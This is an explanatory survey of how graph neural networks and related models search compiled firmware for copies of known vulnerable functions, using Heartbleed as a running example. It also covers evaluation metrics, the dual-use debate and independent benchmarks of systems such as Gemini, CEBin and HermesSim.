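# Finding flaws in compiled code with graph neural networks: defensive use, misuse and disclosure

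## Flaws in compiled code and the two uses of finding them

Most commercial software, including the software inside routers, cameras and printers, reaches its users as a binary, which contains the machine code that a processor runs but not the source code that people wrote. Anyone checking such a program for security flaws has to work from the machine code. Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to help with this. Many are graph neural networks, which treat each function of a program as a diagram of its possible paths and learn to recognise when two diagrams come from the same code. A company can use such a network to find its unpatched devices, but an intruder can also use it to find those devices before the company does.

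### From source code to binary

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a linker joins the resulting pieces into one program or library. This process discards much of what helps people read the code, including function names, variable names, comments and data structure definitions (Ul Haq and Caballero, 2019, *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*). Firmware, the software built into a device, is usually available only as machine code.

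A disassembler reverses part of the translation by turning the bytes back into readable instructions. It also works out where functions begin and end, and splits each function into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jumps in the middle. The function's control-flow graph has an arrow wherever execution can pass from one block to another. An if-statement appears as a block with two arrows leaving it, and a loop as an arrow back to an earlier block. An analyst can then see what the function does, but the original names and comments are still missing.

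Comparing binaries is difficult mainly because the same source code can be translated in many ways. To set a register (a small storage slot in the processor) to zero, a compiler can move a zero into it or combine the register with itself in a way that always gives zero, and the two methods produce different bytes. Compilers make thousands of such choices, and they make them differently. *VEXIR2Vec* (2023), a paper on comparing binaries across processors, shows that GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, produce different mixes of instructions from the same source. The output also depends on the optimisation level, which sets how hard the compiler works to make the program fast. At higher levels the compiler may copy the body of a small function into the places that call it, which alters the control-flow graph. Compiling for another type of processor can change all of the code, since ARM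 and x86 chips have different instruction sets and may even store the bytes of a number in a different order. Even two runs of one compiler with identical settings can produce different files, because the file header may record the date.

An exact match is therefore too strict a test. Ideally, researchers would test whether two programs behave identically on every input, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so they measure similarity instead. Comparing the text of the instructions takes little computation, but reordering them can make the comparison fail. Comparing behaviour still works after most changes, but it takes too much computation on large programs. Ul Haq and Caballero place graph comparison between these two methods, which partly explains why graph neural networks looked attractive for this task.

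Such a network starts with a few numbers for each basic block, such as how many instructions and calls it contains. Over several rounds, it collects the numbers from each block's neighbours and uses them to revise the block's own. Mitra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) call these two steps aggregation and update in *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations*. The network then condenses the whole function into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of similar functions closer together. Similarity search ranks the functions in a collection of binaries by how close their embeddings are to that of a given function.

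### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that web servers, mail servers and many devices use to secure their connections. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the message back. The new code never compared the stated length with the real one, so a sender who overstated the length got back the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that this memory could hold passwords and private encryption keys.

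The missing check was a vulnerability, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a flaw that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A heartbeat request with a false length was an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to cause a breach. The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Heartbleed's number is CVE-2014-0160.

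The flawed version came out in March 2012, and nobody reported the problem for two years. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. On 1 April Google told the OpenSSL team, following coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later. A security firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently a day later, which cut the private period short. On 7 April OpenSSL (2014) released a corrected version and told users who could not upgrade to rebuild the library without heartbeat.

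Until 7 April, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the vendor had issued no fix. Usage varies, and the definition in *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, depends on whether the flaw was previously unknown. From 7 April, Heartbleed was an n-day, meaning that it was public and had a fix, but was still open on every machine whose owner had not installed the fix. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* gives "one-day" as another name for an n-day.

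The recorded attacks all fall in the n-day period. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to use Heartbleed before its publication, although the recordings cover only some months and would miss attacks on other networks. The first recorded attempt came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By 9 April, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC NZ (2014), had warned that exploit code was publicly available.

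The hundred most popular websites all had the fix within 48 hours. Devices were harder to fix because manufacturers had built OpenSSL into them. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 distinct sets of affected devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, network storage, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Their scan of 24 April found 588,686 vulnerable machines. Of these, 56% were embedded devices, and the researchers judged that administrators probably could not patch many of them. The owner of a printer, for example, cannot simply replace one library inside it and has to wait for the manufacturer to issue new firmware.

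Heartbleed is an extreme case of a common pattern. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2017) observe in *Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection*, which introduced the Gemini search system, that a single bug in source code can spread to hundreds of devices with different processors. They cite an earlier study in which 80.4% of vendor-issued firmware contained multiple known vulnerabilities. Heartbleed was unusually easy to test for from outside, because a vulnerable server responded differently from a safe one to a harmless malformed request. Many flaws can't be detected over the network, so someone has to open the firmware and look for the vulnerable code.

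### Known flaws and unreported ones

People use "vulnerability detection" for two different tasks. In the first, the searcher has a function known to be flawed, such as OpenSSL's heartbeat code, and looks for every other copy of it. Ul Haq and Caballero call this bug search and consider it arguably the most popular use of binary comparison; 15 of the 61 methods in their survey demonstrate it. In the second, a model predicts whether a function contains a flaw that nobody has reported, without a known example to compare it with.

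Bug search could not have found Heartbleed in 2013, because nobody had identified the flawed function to search with. A month after the announcement, it could have picked out the heartbeat code in a camera's firmware. Someone would still have had to check whether that copy was the old version, since the fix adds only a length check and leaves the function much the same. Once a flaw is known, a fix usually exists and an exploit may exist too, so defenders and attackers need to locate the copies. Whoever finds an unreported flaw still has to develop the fix or the exploit.

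Manual review and fuzzing are older methods for both tasks. In manual review, a person reads the code, which can catch subtle errors but is slow and depends on the reader. One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the change that introduced Heartbleed and missed the flaw, though Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught it. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for faults. Its great advantage is that each report includes an input that triggers the fault. But the program has to run, which is awkward for firmware written for unusual hardware, and the inputs have to reach the faulty code. An over-read like Heartbleed may also not cause a crash, so a fuzzer needs an added memory checker to detect it. A learned model doesn't need to run the program, takes little human time per function, and can go through millions of functions. But it only produces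 a score, so someone still has to confirm the flaw by reading or testing.

### Measuring a search

Suppose a searcher compares the flawed heartbeat function, the query, with five functions from a device. Two of them, B and C, are copies of the query. The model ranks the five as follows.

| Rank | Function | Similarity score | Copy of the flawed code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.94 | no |
| 2 | B | 0.91 | yes |
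| 3 | C | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | D | 0.42 | no |
| 5 | E | 0.15 | no |

AUC is the chance that the model scores a random true match above a random non-match. Comparing the two copies, B and C, with the three other functions, A, D and E, gives six pairs. The model scores both copies above D and E but below A, so it ranks four of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

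Recall among the first k results is the share of all true copies that appear in the top k places. Here it is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2, and 1 for k = 3. Precision is the share of those k results that are true copies, which is two thirds for k = 3. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over many queries, of 1 divided by the position of the first true copy. This query contributes 1/2 because its first true copy is in second place. If another query had a true copy in first place, it would contribute 1, and the mean for the two would be 0.75.

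These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Even at an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, about 30,000 functions in a collection of a million unrelated ones will, on average, score higher than a true copy. A model with that AUC may rank most copies near the top and a few very far down, or it may rank nearly all of them too low to be inspected. AUC alone cannot distinguish these cases, so an analyst with time to inspect fifty results also needs to know the model's recall at fifty.

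### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if people can use it constructively or destructively, which is roughly how *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains the term for AI. Mitra and colleagues survey graph neural networks in security purely as aids to defence, but nothing in the mathematics limits them to that use. Defensive and hostile uses can also be hard to tell apart. For example, checks for the Heartbleed flaw looked much like attacks in network traffic. Durumeric and colleagues counted 5,948 attempts to exploit the flaw after its publication, and 3,964 of those came from a single popular service for checking whether a site was vulnerable.

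Some security researchers judge a tool by how far its output is from an attack. In *CyberDualEval*, a test of how language models handle security requests, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) divide that distance into analysis, proof of concept and exploit. For a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP, the analysis explains which function mishandles an error, the proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker, and the exploit gives the attacker a command line on the server. They class help with analysis as safe and help with exploits as risky, and grade proofs of concept by how much work remains to turn them into exploits. Similarly, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that traditional fuzzers yield only findings that do no harm by themselves, and require the kind of infrastructure defenders have.

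By this standard, a similarity search seems mild for unreported flaws, since it only produces a list of functions. That judgment is less convincing for known flaws, because how much work remains for an attacker depends on what other people have already published. Two days after Heartbleed was announced, an intruder could download an exploit and needed only to find a vulnerable system.

Defenders and attackers can use the same search results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) leaves open which side gains more from them. It gives a familiar argument for each side. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and patch all of them. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker can be caught at each one.

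Heartbleed provides some evidence that finding vulnerable machines helps defenders. Three weeks after the flaw was announced, Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the network contacts responsible for vulnerable machines into two groups and sent the contacts in one group lists of their vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of the notified contacts had begun patching, against 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. The most common reasons they gave for having machines still unpatched were that they did not control those servers or that their own scans had missed them. Seventeen answers are few, but they fit the experiment's finding that telling operators which machines to patch made a difference, at least where they were able to patch.

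The experiment left out embedded devices because many of their owners had no patch to install. An owner who learned that a security camera contained the flawed code could unplug it or wait for the manufacturer to release a patch, while an intruder with the same information could try to exploit the flaw immediately.

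## How a graph neural network finds copies of a known flaw

Xu and colleagues describe Gemini, their 2017 search system, as the first to compute embeddings of binary functions with a neural network. Newer systems outperform it, but many keep its basic plan of computing each function's embedding once and then comparing only the embeddings.

### One function through Gemini

Xu and colleagues use as their example the OpenSSL function that answers heartbeat messages over DTLS, a version of the encryption protocol for connections that can lose packets. IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler, produces the function's control-flow graph. A plug-in then describes each basic block by seven attributes: its string constants, its numeric constants, its numbers of transfer instructions, calls, arithmetic instructions and total instructions, and the number of blocks that come directly after it in the graph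 (its offspring).

These attributes leave out most processor-specific details, such as register names. The same block compiled for an ARM chip and an x86 chip may have no bytes in common, yet both versions may contain two calls. But very different blocks can also look alike. A block that adds two numbers and a block that subtracts them can have identical attributes, so Gemini depends heavily on how the blocks are connected.

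The network represents each block by an embedding of 64 numbers, all of which start at zero. In every round it recomputes the embedding of each block $v$ by this rule:

$$\mu_v^{(t)} = \tanh\Big(W_1 x_v + \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_u^{(t-1)}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $\mu_v^{(t)}$ is the embedding of block $v$ after round $t$, and $x_v$ is the list of its seven attributes. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours in the graph, and the sum adds up their embeddings from the previous round. $W_1$ is a matrix of learned weights that converts the seven attributes into 64 numbers. $\sigma$ is a small two-layer neural network, $\sigma(l) = P_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P_2\,l)$, where $l$ is the sum over the neighbours, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are also learned matrices, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Finally, tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. All blocks of all functions share the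 same matrices, so one trained network can process a function of any size.

A simplified example shows how information moves through a function with three blocks in a row, A, B and C, where only A contains a call. Each block has a single value instead of 64, and the example omits the matrices, $\sigma$ and tanh. In each round, a block's new value is its own number of calls plus the previous values of the blocks next to it.

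| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1 the neighbours have nothing to pass on, so each block receives only its own attributes. The call in A affects B in round 2 and C in round 3, because B must receive the information before passing it on. Gemini runs five rounds, and Xu and colleagues say that each block then reflects code up to five steps away. Strictly, the distance is four jumps, or five blocks counting the starting one, because the first round covers only the block itself. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy on functions with at least ten blocks was best with five rounds or more. They explain that information needs about that many steps to cross most of such a graph.

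After the fifth round Gemini adds up the embeddings of all the blocks and multiplies the sum by a last learned matrix, $W_2$:

$$\phi(g) = W_2 \sum_{v} \mu_v^{(5)}$$

The result, $\phi(g)$, is the embedding of the whole graph $g$, again 64 numbers. The order in which the disassembler happens to list the blocks makes no difference to a sum. To compare two functions with graphs $g$ and $g'$, Gemini takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

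$$\mathrm{Sim}(g, g') = \frac{\phi(g)\cdot\phi(g')}{\lVert\phi(g)\rVert\;\lVert\phi(g')\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the embeddings' vector lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in one embedding leaves the score unchanged.

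### Learning what counts as the same function

The matrices start without useful values, and training has to supply them. Xu and colleagues give the network pairs of functions along with the right answers, and adjust the matrices in small steps to reduce the total error:

$$\min_{W_1,\,P_1,\,P_2,\,W_2}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\mathrm{Sim}(g_i, g_i') - y_i\big)^2$$

$K$ is the number of pairs, $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the two graphs in pair $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if the functions count as similar and −1 if they do not. A similar pair with a score of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total, while a dissimilar pair with the same score adds 3.24. Each function in a pair has its own copy of the network, and the two copies share all their weights, an arrangement called a Siamese network.

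A compiler can produce labelled pairs in bulk, whereas labelling enough by hand would take far too long. Two binary functions count as similar if they come from the same source function and dissimilar otherwise. Xu and colleagues compiled two versions of OpenSSL for x86, ARM and MIPS processors at four optimisation levels and obtained 129,365 graphs. For each graph in the training set they drew one match and one non-match at random, redrawing both in each of 100 passes through the data. They never divided the compiled forms of a source function between the training and test sets, so the network could not score well by memorising functions.

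This rule for similarity is convenient but does not quite fit the purpose, because a fixed function may differ only slightly from the flawed one, as with Heartbleed. Xu and colleagues point out that such a pair should count as similar in a search for plagiarism but as different in a search for vulnerabilities. They therefore trained a general model first and then corrected it for a particular flaw with labels from a human expert.

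### Genius and its codebook

Before 2016, searches that worked across processors mostly compared control-flow graphs directly, pair by pair. One such method could take a month of processor time to prepare and search a single Android image, according to *Scalable Graph-based Bug Search for Firmware Images*. In that 2016 paper, Feng, Zhou and colleagues presented a faster system called Genius, which uses a codebook of 16 representative graphs, an idea borrowed from image search. Genius compares each function's graph with these 16 and records its similarity to the closest ones. This list of similarities is the function's embedding.

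To compare two graphs, Genius pairs their blocks in the way that minimizes the total difference between paired blocks. This matching does not use the arrows between blocks, so Feng and colleagues added two attributes that describe a block's position: its number of offspring and its betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other blocks run through it.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a codebook with a small invented case. A compiler for MIPS merges two blocks of a function that the x86 version keeps apart. Comparing the graphs directly gives these two versions a similarity of 0.71, but it gives 0.83 for the MIPS version and an unrelated function that shares some of its code, so the wrong function ranks higher. Measured against three reference graphs, the x86 version scores 2/7, 5/7 and 1/7, and the MIPS version 2/6, 5/6 and 1/6. The two lists are proportional,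 so their cosine similarity is 1, while the unrelated function reaches only 0.82. Real cases are less clear-cut. In a test with 1,000 queries, Genius found 27% of the matching functions when only the top result counted, against 0.5% for their reimplementation of discovRE, an earlier system that compared graphs directly after a quick filter.

Genius still needed the slow pairwise matching to choose the representative graphs and to compare each new function with them. Xu and colleagues report that building a codebook from 100,000 functions took more than a week. Gemini outperformed Genius after less than 30 minutes of training and reached its best accuracy in less than ten hours. It also computed embeddings 2,400 to 16,000 times faster than Genius, or 386 times faster on average when the time to extract attributes is included. Gemini was faster partly because it left out betweenness, which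 is slow to calculate. Adding betweenness back made Gemini slightly less accurate, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the network had begun to fit quirks of its training data.

On 26,265 test pairs, Gemini reached an AUC of 0.971 and Genius 0.913. This means Gemini had a 2.9% chance of ranking a random non-matching pair above a random matching one, compared with 8.7% for Genius. All the test functions came from OpenSSL, as did Gemini's training functions, so the result is weak evidence of how well Gemini would work on other software.

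### Searching 420 million functions

For the larger trial, Xu and colleagues used a collection of 33,045 firmware images that Feng and colleagues had gathered for products such as routers and IP cameras. They could unpack 8,128 of the images, about a quarter. These came from 26 vendors and contained 420,558,702 functions.

The researchers searched this collection for two OpenSSL flaws in rounds. Gemini ranked the functions, an expert inspected the top 50 and marked each as vulnerable or not, and the researchers retrained the network on these labels. Then they recomputed the embeddings for a random tenth of the collection and ranked again. Once the embeddings existed, a single query took at most three seconds.

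| Flaw | Vulnerable images in Genius's top 50 | In Gemini's top 50 after feedback | Rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2015-1791 | 14 | 42 | 1 |
| CVE-2014-3508 | 24 | 41 | 3 |

The second flaw was harder because its fix adds only one instruction, which writes a zero into memory, and leaves the control-flow graph unchanged. In Gemini's seven attributes, the fix can show up only as small changes in one block's counts and constants. The most impressive result in the paper is that three rounds of labels were enough to bring out such a small difference.

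The comparison with Genius is not entirely fair to either system. Gemini had an expert's labels and Genius did not, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the network itself. But Feng and colleagues called their 38 hits only "potentially vulnerable" and confirmed 23 of them by hand, so the figures for Genius may be too high.

The top 50 also don't show how many copies the search missed. If the functions in firmware behaved like those in the OpenSSL test, an AUC of 0.971 would mean that about 12 million unrelated functions ranked ahead of a true copy on average. Gemini could still fill most of its top 50 with true copies, presumably because a collection of this size contains many copies and some closely resemble the query. A few vulnerable devices may be enough for an intruder, but a manufacturer who wants to warn every customer needs to find the other copies too.

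Xu and colleagues count less than 12 hours of expert time for each flaw, but their breakdown suggests that much of this was waiting, since each of three rounds needed up to two hours of computing and up to two hours of reading by an experienced analyst. The reading became quicker after the first round because the analyst already knew the code. Applying the finished model to the whole collection took another 12 hours of computing.

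### Comparing functions side by side

Gemini computes each function's embedding separately. If two functions differ in one small place, the 64 numbers in each embedding may not preserve the difference. In *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) proposed a network that processes both functions together.

In their design each block still gathers information from its neighbours, but in every round it is also compared with all the blocks of the other function. The network gives each of those blocks a weight:

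$$a_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\big(s(h_i, h_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big(s(h_i, h_{j'})\big)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current embedding of block $i$ in one function, $h_j$ is that of block $j$ in the other, and $s$ measures how similar they are. The weights for block $i$ add up to 1, and most of the weight goes to the blocks that resemble it best. The network then calculates

$$h_i - \sum_j a_{j \to i}\, h_j ,$$

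which is the difference between block $i$ and its best counterpart, or a blend of the best ones. If the two functions match perfectly and each block puts all its weight on its exact counterpart, the difference is zero everywhere and the two graphs keep identical embeddings. If a block has no good counterpart, the difference enters its next embedding and spreads to its neighbours, so a small discrepancy can grow with each round.

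In experiments on binary functions, three-dimensional shapes and artificial graphs, Li and colleagues found that matching networks consistently outperformed networks that embed each graph separately. On binary functions, they compared matching networks with other methods, including Google's open-source function search tool, according to the survey *Deep Graph Similarity Learning* (2019).

The disadvantage of a matching network is the amount of computation it needs. For two functions of 100 blocks each, it compares 10,000 pairs of blocks in every round. Worse, none of this work can be done in advance. Gemini embeds each function in a collection once and reuses the stored lists for every query, but a matching network has to run again for every function each time the query changes, which is infeasible with 420 million functions.

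A two-stage search avoids most of this computation. *CEBin* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first uses an embedding model to retrieve the functions closest to the query, 50 in most of the experiments and 300 in the search for vulnerabilities. A second model then compares only these candidates with the query, one pair at a time. Both models are transformers (the type of network behind large language models) rather than graph neural networks, and they process a function as a sequence of instructions.

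Wang and colleagues also changed how the first model is trained. Gemini learned from one non-match at a time, which is poor preparation for a search where nearly every function is a non-match. CEBin keeps the embeddings of 8,192 earlier functions in memory during training and uses them all as non-matches for each new query. They tested CEBin on software they had used in its general pre-training but not in its training to match functions. The first model ranked the right function first among 10,000 candidates in 47% of searches. Adding the second model raised this to 87%.

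The older graph systems did badly in the same paper. When matching x64 functions across optimisation levels, again among 10,000 candidates, Gemini ranked the right function first in 13% of searches and Genius in 18%, compared with 84.5% for CEBin. Xu and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Gemini beat Genius on their OpenSSL pairs, so that lead seems to have depended on the test.

To test the search for known flaws, Wang and colleagues compiled the programs themselves, so they knew where every vulnerable function was and could measure recall. That is impossible on firmware from real devices, where nobody knows the total. Their benchmark has 187 CVEs and about 27 million functions, of which 12,086 are vulnerable. Their system, CEBin, had an average recall of about 86%, compared with 17% for an embedding network of the kind Li and colleagues described and 16% for Trex, an earlier transformer.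 Some of the software in the benchmark, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl, also appears in CEBin's training data, which may have made the search easier. A query among four million functions took 3.1 seconds.

CEBin finds copies of a function but cannot determine whether a copy has the fix, a limitation Wang and colleagues list. It also misidentified some neighbouring functions. For example, it wrongly matched a function with three fewer calls to its vulnerable sister function in OpenSSL, which resizes a block of memory and clears the old contents.

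### Graphs that follow the data

In *Code is not Natural Language* (2024), He, Lin and colleagues introduced HermesSim, which also uses a graph neural network but replaces the control-flow graph with what they call a semantics-oriented graph. A control-flow graph records where execution can go next, but not which instructions use the results of others. It also fixes the order of instructions inside each block, even though the compiler could often have chosen a different order.

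The HermesSim paper gives the example of a program that loads a value from memory, adds 2 to a second value, stores the second value at the address given by the first, and then calls another function. The compiler can swap the load and the addition, because neither needs the other's result. It can't safely swap the store and the call, because the called function might read the same place in memory. HermesSim therefore draws three kinds of arrow. Data arrows connect an instruction to those that use its result, control arrows represent jumps, and effect arrows mark pairs whose order matters for some other reason, usually because both may touch the same memory. The graph leaves out any order that the compiler chose arbitrarily.

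The construction then splits each instruction into its parts and removes most of the registers. A register usually holds a value only briefly between two instructions, so HermesSim connects the two directly. Two versions of a function that differ only in which registers they use therefore get the same graph. Gemini leaves much of this to training or loses the detail in its seven counts.

He and colleagues tested each step separately. The table comes from *Code is not Natural Language* (He, Weng and Chen, 2023), an article for a wider readership with the same title as their paper. It gives the share of searches that ranked the right function first. The query and target could differ in processor, compiler and optimisation level.

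| What the graph contains | Among 100 functions | Among 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow between blocks | 65.3% | 33.7% |
| Data arrows between instructions | 69.7% | 37.4% |
| Data and control arrows | 71.1% | 38.6% |
| Data, control and effect arrows | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| The same, with instructions split into parts | 73.2% | 41.3% |
| The same, with interchangeable registers removed | 74.5% | 43.8% |

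Each addition helped a little, and together they raised the result among 10,000 functions by ten percentage points over the best control-flow graph. Data arrows alone beat control flow, which suggests that Gemini's choice of graph hurt its results. But even the final version failed to put the right function first in more than half of the larger searches. When only the processor differed and there were 100 candidates, the two approaches did almost equally well, with 94.3% for control flow and 95.5% for HermesSim. Differences between compilers and optimisation levels are evidently harder to handle. In one such test on x64 code, HermesSim had more than twice the recall of a graph matching network.

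The functions that call a function, and those it calls, can also help identify it. In *Know Your Neighborhood*, Collyer, Watson and Phillips (2024) build a small graph of a given function's callers, the functions it calls, and the functions those call in turn. For each function, the network receives six simple numbers, such as its counts of instructions and local variables. A short function that copies memory is hard to recognise from its few instructions alone, but it stands out if hundreds of others call it. Collyer and colleagues expect these relations to survive compilation better than the details inside a function. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of earlier systems, comparing their work mainly with HermesSim.

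### Matching a binary to source code

All of these systems need a compiled copy of the flawed function as the query. When a flaw becomes known, the public usually gets the source code and the patch. An analyst can compile the source, but doesn't know which compiler and settings the manufacturer used, and a wrong choice makes the function harder to match. Recent systems therefore compare binaries with source code directly.

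Some methods first run the binary through a decompiler, a program that turns machine code into C-like code. The output has invented names and awkward structure, but it looks much the same whichever processor the binary was compiled for. The main remaining obstacle is inlining, where the compiler copies one function into another. *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its set of ten large programs, about a third of the binary functions contained code from more than one source function.

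The BScout system starts from the binary and looks for the source of each function in it. It computes embeddings with a language model trained to recognise every source function that went into a binary function, not only the outermost one. A second language model then picks the best of up to ten candidates or rejects them all. If it rejects them, BScout tries again using the function's position in the binary. Functions from one source file tend to lie next to each other, so if the neighbours of an unidentified function all come from a certain file, it probably does too. In one case the correct source function first ranked twentieth, too low to be among the ten candidates, and BScout found it this way.

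On versions of the ten programs without internal function names, which is how most commercial software is shipped, 86% of BScout's matches were correct, but it found only 30% of the true matches. For BinaryAI, a commercial system, the figures were 54% and 10%.

SBIND (Yang, Luo and Li, *Behavioral Containment*, 2026) starts from the source function and uses no trained model. It reduces each function to a few paths, each listing the operations from the function's start to one of its exits. It then measures how much of each source path appears in the binary in the same order, allowing extra operations in between. A function the compiler has copied into a larger one can still match, because its operations are still there. Rare operations, such as a call to a particular library function, count more than common ones.

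In 32,008 searches of binaries without internal names, SBIND ranked the right function first 78% of the time, against 46% for SBridge, an earlier system. SBridge's original evaluation reported 71%. Yang and colleagues reran that evaluation and found that it had left out the searches where SBridge returned no answer and had counted ties for first place as successes. In one search, 185 functions tied for first. SBridge's developers have acknowledged the problems. SBIND's result fell from 89% for programs compiled without optimisation to 66% for optimised ones, and most programs in use are optimised.

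SBIND is also meant to determine whether a copy has the fix, which CEBin does not do. Once it has located the function, it compares the binary with both the flawed and the corrected source, using only the paths that run through the changed lines. Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 CVEs in four software projects. They took 32 binaries without internal names and checked each one for every CVE of its project. Of the 208 checks, 104 were on vulnerable binaries and 104 on binaries with the fix. SBIND correctly reported the flaw in 66 of the vulnerable cases and wrongly reported it in 18 of the fixed ones. Its results varied widely between projects. For FFmpeg, a large collection of video software, it found the flaw in only 4 of the 24 checks on vulnerable binaries. SBridge, which first discards any function that shares no text string with the source, found it in 12.

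## How reliable the search is on real devices

Most published accuracy figures for these systems come from the teams that built them, and each team chose its own test programs. Since 2022 other researchers have compared the systems on the same data, and some have also searched firmware from real devices. Their accuracy figures are mostly lower. They also vary a good deal, because a search gets harder as the collection grows and as more of its functions resemble the query.

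### Ten methods on the same data

*How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, 2022) tried to establish which methods worked best. Researchers had by then published more than a hundred papers on the subject, but most compared a new method with only a couple of older ones. Of the 61 methods in Ul Haq and Caballero's survey, only 12 came with software that others could obtain. Marcelli and colleagues therefore picked ten representative methods, rebuilt or adapted most of them, and trained nearly all the learned ones on the same functions.

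The functions came from seven open-source projects, compiled with several versions of GCC and Clang for six types of processor and at five optimisation levels. In the hardest test, a query and its match could differ in compiler, compiler version, processor type and optimisation level, and the model had to pick the match from among 100 wrong candidates.

| Method | AUC | Right function ranked first |
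|---|---|---|
| Graph embedding network (Li, Gu and colleagues) | 0.87 | 44% |
| Graph matching network (Li, Gu and colleagues) | 0.86 | 45% |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 28% |
| SAFE, which treats instructions as text | 0.83 | 9% |

Gemini's designers had reported an AUC of 0.971 on their own OpenSSL functions. In this comparison, even the best embedding network ranked the right function first in fewer than half of the searches. Each search included only 100 wrong candidates, while a single firmware image can contain tens of thousands of functions. BinaryAI did much better, with an AUC of 0.98 and the right function first in 83% of searches, but its developers ran that test themselves, on a subset without MIPS code.

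Gemini and SAFE have almost the same AUC, yet Gemini put the right function first three times as often. Fu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection*, explain how this can happen. AUC uses random pairs of functions, and two random functions usually look nothing alike, so a model can easily tell most non-matches from matches. In a search, the model has to separate the true copy from the few functions that resemble it most. Fu and colleagues found that 16 of the 24 systems they surveyed had relied on AUC or the curve it is calculated from. In their own tests, a version of BinaryAI had the highest AUC, 0.992, but only 32% of its top five results were right. A variant of Gemini had a lower AUC, 0.981, but 45% of its top five results were right.

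The contents of the collection can matter more than the choice of model. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 random queries, each against 100,000 functions. When the collection included functions identical to the query, that version of BinaryAI ranked a correct function first 99.8% of the time. When they removed the identical functions, the figure fell to 28.6%. A test that keeps such duplicates mostly measures whether a model can recognise identical code.

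Marcelli and colleagues also searched the encryption libraries of two home routers for ten vulnerable OpenSSL functions. Four of the functions were vulnerable in the first router, which has an ARM processor. With queries compiled for ARM, Google's open-source search tool ranked the four at 1, 1, 1 and 851. The tool in effect missed one of the four flaws, even though its mean reciprocal rank, counting anything below tenth place as zero, was a respectable-sounding 0.75. On the second router, which has a MIPS processor, the tool ranked no vulnerable function in the top ten with queries compiled for MIPS.

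The graph embedding network was steadier, but its results still depended on the query. It ranked the first router's four functions at 4, 1, 1 and 44 with ARM queries, and at 97, 5, 1 and 138 with MIPS queries. An analyst who read fifty results per query would have found all four flaws with the ARM queries and two with the MIPS queries.

### Why the wrong functions rank first

Gemini adds up the embeddings of a function's blocks to get one embedding for the whole function. Different lists of numbers can have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do, so two unrelated functions can end up with nearly identical embeddings. Fu and colleagues call this embedding collision. In one of their examples, Gemini produced very similar embeddings for an OpenSSL function with 48 blocks and another with 92, even though the embeddings of the individual blocks were different.

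They then inspected the answers counted as wrong among the top five results of 100 random queries and attributed 95% of them to collision. The other 5% were right answers under another name, so they attributed every real error to collision. The 95% is less informative than it looks, because any wrong function near the top must have an embedding close to the query's, whatever the reason. The pair of OpenSSL functions is better evidence, because the researchers found that the sum caused the similarity.

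Matching functions by their control flow also causes errors. One part of BinaryAI recognises functions by the pattern of connections between their blocks. Fu and colleagues point out that 90% of functions have fewer than 100 blocks, usually with simple connections, so a large collection contains many unrelated functions of almost the same shape.

The search can also miss the right function when a compiler changes its shape. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined searches across optimisation levels in which HermesSim failed to rank the right function in its top ten. The compiler had copied different smaller functions into the two versions in 82% of these failures, compared with 33% of all queries. The unshared code averaged 73% of the function's size. HermesSim handled smaller amounts of unshared code well.

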